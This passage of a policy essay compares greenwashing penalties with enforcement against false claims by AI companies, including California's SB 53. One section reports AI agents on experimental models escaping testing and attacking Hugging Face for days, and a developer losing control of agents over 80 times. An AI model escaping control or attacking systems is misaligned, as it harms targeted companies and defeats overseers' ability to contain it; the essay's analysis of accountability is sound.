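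The accusation doesn't prove a violation, but the dispute suggests that the published documents were specific enough for an outsider to compare the company's promise with its conduct, which few of the annual reports would allow. But the company had written the ambiguous rule itself, and the law set no common standard for interpreting it.

The public can see much less about incidents, because the state keeps those reports confidential and won't publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027. Even then, it will be hard to tell whether a low total means that few incidents happened, that developers missed some, or that they decided some didn't qualify.

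A study like Downar's would be difficult to do for SB 53. The law covers all the leading American developers at once, and most are also subject to the European rules, so there is no obvious comparison group. Several had published safety frameworks before the law required them, so a simple before-and-after comparison would understate the effect of public pressure and might miss the effect of the law. Developers just below the $500 million revenue threshold could serve as a comparison, but there are few of them and their models are usually less capable.

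Researchers could still measure narrower things, such as how often developers change a threshold shortly before a model would cross it, how long after release they publish test results, and whether outside evaluators get the same results when they rerun the tests. A group that collected these figures from developers' past documents could compare 2025 with 2026 now, without waiting for the state's summary. Illinois's audits, which start in 2028, may give a better test, because auditors will be able to see whether a developer followed its framework in cases that were never made public.

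## Do penalties for false claims make reports honest?

An auditor in Illinois may find that a developer broke its own framework, but someone still has to penalize the company if it told the public otherwise. Regulators have the most practice at this with greenwashing, meaning false or misleading claims about environmental performance. Most greenwashing penalties come from laws that don't mention the environment. The SEC uses anti-fraud rules for investment advisers, Australia's regulator uses a ban on misleading statements about financial services, and consumer agencies use rules on deceptive advertising. Each compares what a company told the public with what its own records show.

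### The DWS case

DWS, a German fund manager that Deutsche Bank controls, promoted itself as a leader in ESG investing, which takes account of environmental, social and governance matters. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2023), DWS's American arm had a policy on its website from January 2019 under which analysts were supposed to consider important ESG risks in their valuations, recommendations and research reports, even for funds without "ESG" in the name. Analysts also had a tool, the ESG Engine, that graded thousands of companies from A to F.

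In December 2019 the firm paid an investment magazine to run an interview headed "When ESG is in your DNA". In it, a senior executive claimed that "every" investment team used the tool to make decisions. The firm's marketing reviewers had changed "every" to "most", but the magazine printed the original wording and nobody at the firm noticed.

Some of the firm's senior portfolio managers had never heard of the policy or weren't sure it applied to them. In 2018 and 2019, one employee in Frankfurt checked research reports occasionally, without a formal process or records. The report template had no required field for ESG. Late in 2020, a larger team sampled that year's research notes and found that only about 54% of the notes on shares and 21% of the notes on bonds mentioned ESG criteria. The firm left the policy and the interview online and kept giving prospective clients the same answers.

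An analyst may consider ESG risks without writing them down, so the sample doesn't prove that anyone ignored the policy, and the SEC didn't need to prove it. The SEC found that managers couldn't tell whether their staff followed the policy, and that the firm should not have advertised it without a way to check. The rules it applied cover negligence, so it didn't have to show intent to deceive either. If an AI developer promised to test every model for dangerous abilities but kept no record of the tests, a regulator with similar rules could use the same reasoning.

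DWS's American arm paid $19 million to settle the SEC's ESG case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's headline figure, in *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023), includes $6 million for an unrelated case. Stradley Ronon, a law firm, compares the $19 million with earlier ESG settlements of $1.5 million by BNY Mellon's investment adviser and $4 million by Goldman Sachs's. DWS's American arm managed about $70 billion in mutual funds and similar accounts, not counting those with ESG in the name, so it paid about 27 cents for every $1,000 in those accounts.

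In April 2025 prosecutors in Frankfurt fined DWS another €25 million for what ESG Dive describes as a negligent offence concerning marketing, documentation and controls. The prosecutors objected to claims that DWS was a "leader" in ESG and that ESG was "an integral part of our DNA", according to AFP's *German asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025). American courts often dismiss such boasts as "puffery", too vague to rely on. The SEC had built its case mainly on the published policy and the word "every", which records could contradict. DWS accepted the German fine and admitted that its marketing had been "sometimes exuberant".

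ESG Today's *Deutsche Bank’s DWS Fined $27 Million for Greenwashing* traces the case to August 2021, when Desiree Fixler, DWS's former sustainability chief, alleged that the firm had misrepresented how much of its money it invested using ESG criteria. Neither authority found the problem by reading DWS's reports. Police raided the firm's offices in May 2022, and the chief executive resigned the next day. The German fine came 44 months after Fixler's allegations and more than six years after the policy went online.

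The allegations also hurt DWS's share price, according to Claims Journal's *Deutsche Bank’s DWS Pays $27M in German Greenwashing Case* (2025), so the fines were probably not its largest cost. DWS added an ESG section to its research template in September 2021, most of a year after its own sample had shown the gap and a month after Fixler went public. The timing suggests that publicity sped up the fix, though the SEC dates the first improvements to the internal findings. *DWS was not the only one to lay it on too thick*, a commentary in the German financial newspaper Börsen-Zeitung, called the fine right but the raids excessive, and pointed out that competitors had exaggerated too.

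### Three Australian funds

Australia's regulator, ASIC, won court penalties in three greenwashing cases. Two were against the pension fund operators Mercer and Active Super, and the third was against Vanguard, which ran a bond fund.

| Fund | Claim | What it held | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer, August 2024 | Its "Sustainable Plus" options excluded thermal coal and similar fuels, alcohol and gambling | 15 fossil fuel companies, 15 alcohol producers and 19 gambling companies | A$11.3 million |
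| Vanguard, September 2024 | It screened out bonds from issuers in industries such as fossil fuels | About 74% of the fund by value had not been through the screen | A$12.9 million |
| Active Super, March 2025 | It had eliminated gambling, coal mining and oil sands, and Russian investments were "out" | A casino operator, a coal miner, Shell and Gazprom | A$10.5 million |

The cases against Mercer and Active Super were easier to prove than the one against DWS, because those two funds had named industries they would not invest in. A regulator can compare the exclusions with the fund's investments without having to establish an analyst's reasoning. For Vanguard, ASIC had to show what research had been done for the index that the fund tracked, and Vanguard admitted that many of the issuers had not been researched.

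The judges in the two pension cases blamed missing systems more than deliberate lies. ASIC quotes the judge in Mercer's case as tracing the false statements to a failure to check ESG claims and enforce the exclusions. According to ASIC's *Active Super ordered to pay $10.5 million penalty*, the judge in the other case held senior management responsible and complained that the fund had defended itself with "a host of contrived arguments".

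The law firm Ashurst reports that ASIC first sought A$21.6 million from Vanguard and that the court reduced the penalty by 25% for cooperation, which implies a starting figure of about A$17.2 million. Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, adds that the penalty covered only conduct Vanguard had admitted, and that ASIC lost the main disputed point, about the wording of a product disclosure statement. The three wins therefore came partly from companies choosing not to fight. The court also ordered Vanguard to publish a notice describing its conduct (Federal Court of Australia, 2024).

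### Rules written for green claims

Under general law, a regulator has to wait for a misleading claim and then show why it is misleading. Several governments have tried to require companies to have proof of a claim before they make it.

Britain went the least far. Since 31 May 2024, the FCA's anti-greenwashing rule has required every firm it authorises to make sustainability claims that are fair, clear, not misleading and consistent with the product. Firms already had a duty to communicate fairly, so the rule mostly clarified how that duty applied to green claims. The FCA announced no fine under the rule in its first year. In April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, gained a stronger power to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court first.

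The EU's Empowering Consumers directive has applied since 27 September 2026. Companies selling to consumers may no longer call a product "eco-friendly" or "green" unless they can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. They can't call it climate neutral based on carbon credits, or use a sustainability label without backing from a public authority or a certification scheme. A claim about the future, such as net zero by 2040, needs a detailed public plan with measurable targets, and an independent expert must check progress regularly.

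The rule on future claims would be interesting to copy for AI. Under it, if Merrow, the invented developer, promised that its next model would refuse all requests for help with weapons, it would have to publish its plan for doing so and let an outsider follow the work. At present it could make the promise, release a model that failed, and say that the technology had proved harder than expected.

The European Commission proposed a stricter law, the Green Claims Directive, in March 2023. It would have required companies to support each environmental claim with evidence and have an accredited verifier approve the claim before they used it. Opponents objected to the cost, especially for very small firms. In June 2025 the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, and negotiators cancelled their last planned meeting. The directive has been stalled since. Checking claims in advance is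 slow even for simple products such as shampoo. An AI developer that releases a model every few months would need a verifier who could rerun dangerous-capability tests in days.

In June 2024, Canada amended its Competition Act to put the burden of proof on companies that make claims about the environmental benefits of their business. These claims needed "adequate and proper substantiation in accordance with internationally recognized methodology". The penalty could reach 3% of worldwide revenue, and from June 2025 private groups could ask the Competition Tribunal for permission to bring cases. Companies complained that it was unclear which methods qualified. In its November 2025 budget, the government proposed to keep the duty to substantiate claims but remove the reference to international methodology and the provision allowing private groups to bring cases.

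Legislators who want AI developers to follow "recognised methods" would run into the same problem as Canada. Canadian companies thought the phrase was too uncertain, even though carbon accountants have the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. There is no equivalent for estimating how often people misuse a model.

### Saying less

Companies can avoid penalties for false claims by making fewer claims. Keeping quiet about real environmental work is called greenhushing. If greenhushing is common, penalties make the remaining reports more accurate but leave readers with less information.

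The most quoted evidence comes from South Pole, a Swiss firm that sells climate advice and carbon credits. In its 2022 survey of about 1,200 companies, nearly a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets didn't plan to publicise them. In a survey of about 1,400 companies published in January 2024, 58% said they were cutting back on climate communication. The companies were stating their intentions, and only those interested enough in the subject answered. South Pole would also gain customers if companies felt they needed help with what to say. The surveys don't show how much true information companies withheld.

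Companies also stay silent for reasons other than fear of the law. *Greenhushing* (Xavier Font and co-authors, 2017) found that small tourism businesses in an English national park told customers about only 30% of what they did for sustainability, mostly because they didn't want to put off guests who had come to enjoy themselves. Large American companies have had another reason in the last few years, because politicians hostile to ESG investing may attack them even for true claims.

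Canada offers better evidence, because the timing is clear and companies gave their reasons. When the amendment became law in June 2024, Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands producers, removed nearly everything from its website and blamed the new rules. In April 2025, Royal Bank of Canada dropped its goal of providing C$500 billion in sustainable finance, citing the law. However, the bank also said its method might not have measured some of that finance properly, and campaigners had already complained to the competition authority that the oil group's advertising was misleading. Legislators may have wanted some of these claims withdrawn. Readers lose information only if a withdrawn claim was true, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it was.

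Australia's first mandatory climate reports may show a milder form of the same effect, if Finity is right that scrutiny of green claims led some companies to publish weaker targets. Those companies may have become less ambitious, or they may have become more honest about targets they never expected to meet.

There is good evidence that greenhushing happens, but poor evidence of how much. Compulsory reporting limits it, because a company that has to report its Scope 1 emissions can't leave them out to avoid the risk of a fine. Penalties and compulsory reporting therefore work better together. Companies can avoid penalties by staying silent when reporting is voluntary, and they can make false claims in compulsory reports if nobody punishes them for it.

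### AI-washing

AI-washing means making false or misleading claims about a company's AI, including what it can do. The SEC brought its first such cases in March 2024 against two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, using some of the same provisions as in the DWS case. Delphia had told investors that it used its clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies would do well, but it had never built such a system. It admitted this when SEC inspectors asked in 2021, then went on making similar claims. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000 to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

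Later cases involved more money and wider gaps between what companies claimed and what their AI did. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice systems to drive-through restaurants, had claimed that its AI removed the need for staff to take orders, although people intervened in the vast majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine because of Presto's poor finances. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed purchases automatically. According to the prosecutors, contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand and the real automation rate was effectively zero.

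The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive practices, has pursued similar exaggerations. Workado advertised a tool that it said could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC cited independent tests that found 53% accuracy on ordinary writing, little better than chance, and in 2025 it ordered the company to stop making claims it couldn't support. The specific figure made the claim testable, whereas the FTC would have had nothing to measure if Workado had advertised only "industry-leading" detection.

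The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order, and the company risks a large fine if it later breaks the order. The commission can also cancel an order, as it did in December 2025 with its 2024 order against the writing tool Rytr, because it no longer thought the case justified.

All these companies overstated what their AI did. An enforcer could check by asking to see the algorithm or watching a customer order food. A developer that understates how dangerous its model is does the opposite, and the proof is in tests that it ran on its own computers and may not have finished.

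### False claims about safety

SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, is the first American law to specifically address false claims about AI risk. It prohibits frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

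The ban has a firmer constitutional basis than the reporting duties because the First Amendment does not protect misleading statements made to sell a product. But the penalty is modest, capped at $1 million as it is for failing to report, and only the attorney general can seek it. A fine deters a false claim only if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds what the company gains from the claim. For a developer with a one-in-ten chance of paying the maximum, the expected cost would be $100,000, which the smallest developer covered by the penalty earns in less than two hours.

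In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, the first public complaint of its kind against a developer. No penalty under the law appears to have followed by early December. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, he relied on older laws. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers harm to a whole community.

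The case concerns an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked the company for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this from Hugging Face. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments under constant monitoring, because it broke its own internal policies and missed earlier signs of escape. As in the DWS case, the argument is that a company's internal practice did not match its public promises, in this case about safety.

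OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). That may be true, but it is a better answer to the claim that the testing was dangerous than to the claim that the assurances were false. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

The state also complains that OpenAI gave it too little information. It served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and alleges that OpenAI replied with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI did tell the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October it had published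 19 cases of misbehaviour. The two figures may not count the same thing, since a published case can cover many instances, but readers of OpenAI's blog couldn't have known about the larger one.

The older Unfair Competition Law could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53. A court can impose up to $2,500 for each violation and has some freedom in deciding what counts as one. If it counted each of 100,000 misled Californian subscribers as a violation, the maximum would be $250 million. The law also applies to developers with less than $500 million in revenue, such as Merrow. This supports the view that existing law is enough, at least for punishing false statements.

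Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, claiming that they had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal warnings (AP, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). In mid-October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law. The agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could be expensive and force changes to its models. The FTC has not accused either company of anything, but it has demanded internal records that neither company had to publish.

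### True but incomplete

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling was the early warning threshold in the company's own framework. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), a Benzinga news item for investors, repeated the company's view that it was not yet working twice as fast.

METR had read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's figure of 1.97 came from one of the company's indicators, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

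METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. It disagreed about the threshold, which METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed already.

The published sentence was not false, because Anthropic's best estimate was 1.97, which is below two. But suppose, for illustration, that the true figure was equally likely to lie above or below 1.97 and that the estimate had a standard error of 0.2. The chance that the true figure exceeded two would then be about 44%. A reader told "not yet" would probably have guessed a much lower chance. Anthropic believed its estimate was on the high side, which would reduce the 44%, but evidently not to a level the company thought negligible.

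A prosecutor would have trouble with this. The nearest guidance from the Supreme Court is *Omnicare* (2015), a case about opinions in a prospectus. The Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would need. It also said that an opinion isn't misleading just because the company knew of some fact pointing the other way. Anthropic could say that it gave its honest best estimate, and SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect it. Few people would want a rule without that protection, because a developer could then be fined over any minor doubt about an estimate.

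The omission still matters, and no member of the public could have found it. Every example of greenwashing above left evidence that an outsider with legal powers could look for, such as a share in a coal company. Here the only evidence was a sentence in a document that Anthropic had chosen to show METR. Anthropic worried that the supporting data could help competitors, and it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But it is hard to see how publishing that one sentence would have helped a competitor.

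METR got some results without any penalty. It had reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report, and it published both its original review and an updated one because it expected the company to revise the public text (METR, 2026). When a statement is incomplete, a reviewer who can read the private version and say publicly what is missing may do more good than a court, which can act only if the statement was misleading. But the reviewer needs the company's permission, and a company with something serious to hide is the least likely to give it.

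### What an enforcer needs

These cases suggest that a penalty can make a report more honest only under certain conditions. First, the report must make a claim that could turn out to be wrong. The table compares statements that Merrow might make.

| Merrow's statement | What would contradict it | Who could find that out |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is in our DNA" | Almost nothing | Nobody, unless internal documents show that safety hardly figured |
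| "We test every model for help with biological weapons before release" | One release without a test | An auditor, a regulator with a subpoena or an employee |
| "Our detector caught 50% of planted scams in March" | The test log, or a rerun of the test | An auditor with access to the detector |
| "We don't sell to border agencies" | One contract | A regulator, an employee or a journalist |
| "Our model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe" | Evidence that Merrow didn't believe it or had no basis for it | Someone who can read the private analysis |

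The second and fourth are like the Australian funds' exclusions, and a careful lawyer might advise Merrow not to publish them for that reason. Voluntary statements will tend to resemble the first row over time. A legislature can prevent this by specifying what a report must contain, as SB 53 partly does by listing ten subjects for a framework. But the law leaves the wording to the developer, and OpenAI defended itself against the Midas Project by saying that its own wording was ambiguous. A regulator could interpret ambiguity in a framework against the company that wrote it, much as courts often do with unclear contracts.

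Enforcers also need the internal records. A subpoena works only if they already suspect something, and California's experience with OpenAI suggests that a reluctant company can slow the process. The DWS case came to light through an insider, Desiree Fixler. US securities laws encourage such whistleblowers by paying them 10% to 30% of the money collected in larger cases, which would be $1.9 million to $5.7 million for a $19 million penalty.

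SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, and it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators narrowed this group in late amendments. The law would cover a developer's head of safety, but probably not a marketing reviewer who corrected "every" to "most" in a claim and then saw the original wording published. That reviewer might be the only person who knew that the company had seen the error. Extending the protection to all staff and contractors would cost the state very little.

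Regulators also need records to check claims against. In the DWS, Mercer and Active Super cases, authorities objected to the lack of systems for checking claims as much as to the claims themselves. Arnold & Porter's *ESG, Whistleblowing, and Compliance Programs* (2023) advises fund managers to test whether staff follow a published policy, and to give the testers enough time and authority. An AI law could require developers to keep the evidence behind each statement in their frameworks for several years. A developer without that evidence would be in breach, and the state wouldn't have to prove what happened in an unrecorded test.

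The last requirement is protection for careful estimates, which climate regulators already give to Scope 3 figures. Suppose Merrow publishes its estimate of 4,000 scams in a quarter with a range of 2,400 to 6,200, and a later audit finds 9,000 because the detector missed scams that used a trick Merrow didn't know about. Merrow shouldn't be penalized for that error, or next quarter it will publish only what it must. But if it had known about the trick and left those scams out of the test, the same figure would be misleading. The protection should depend on whether Merrow disclosed its method and the doubts it had at the time. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to publish its own sentence about plausibly exceeding two to keep the protection.
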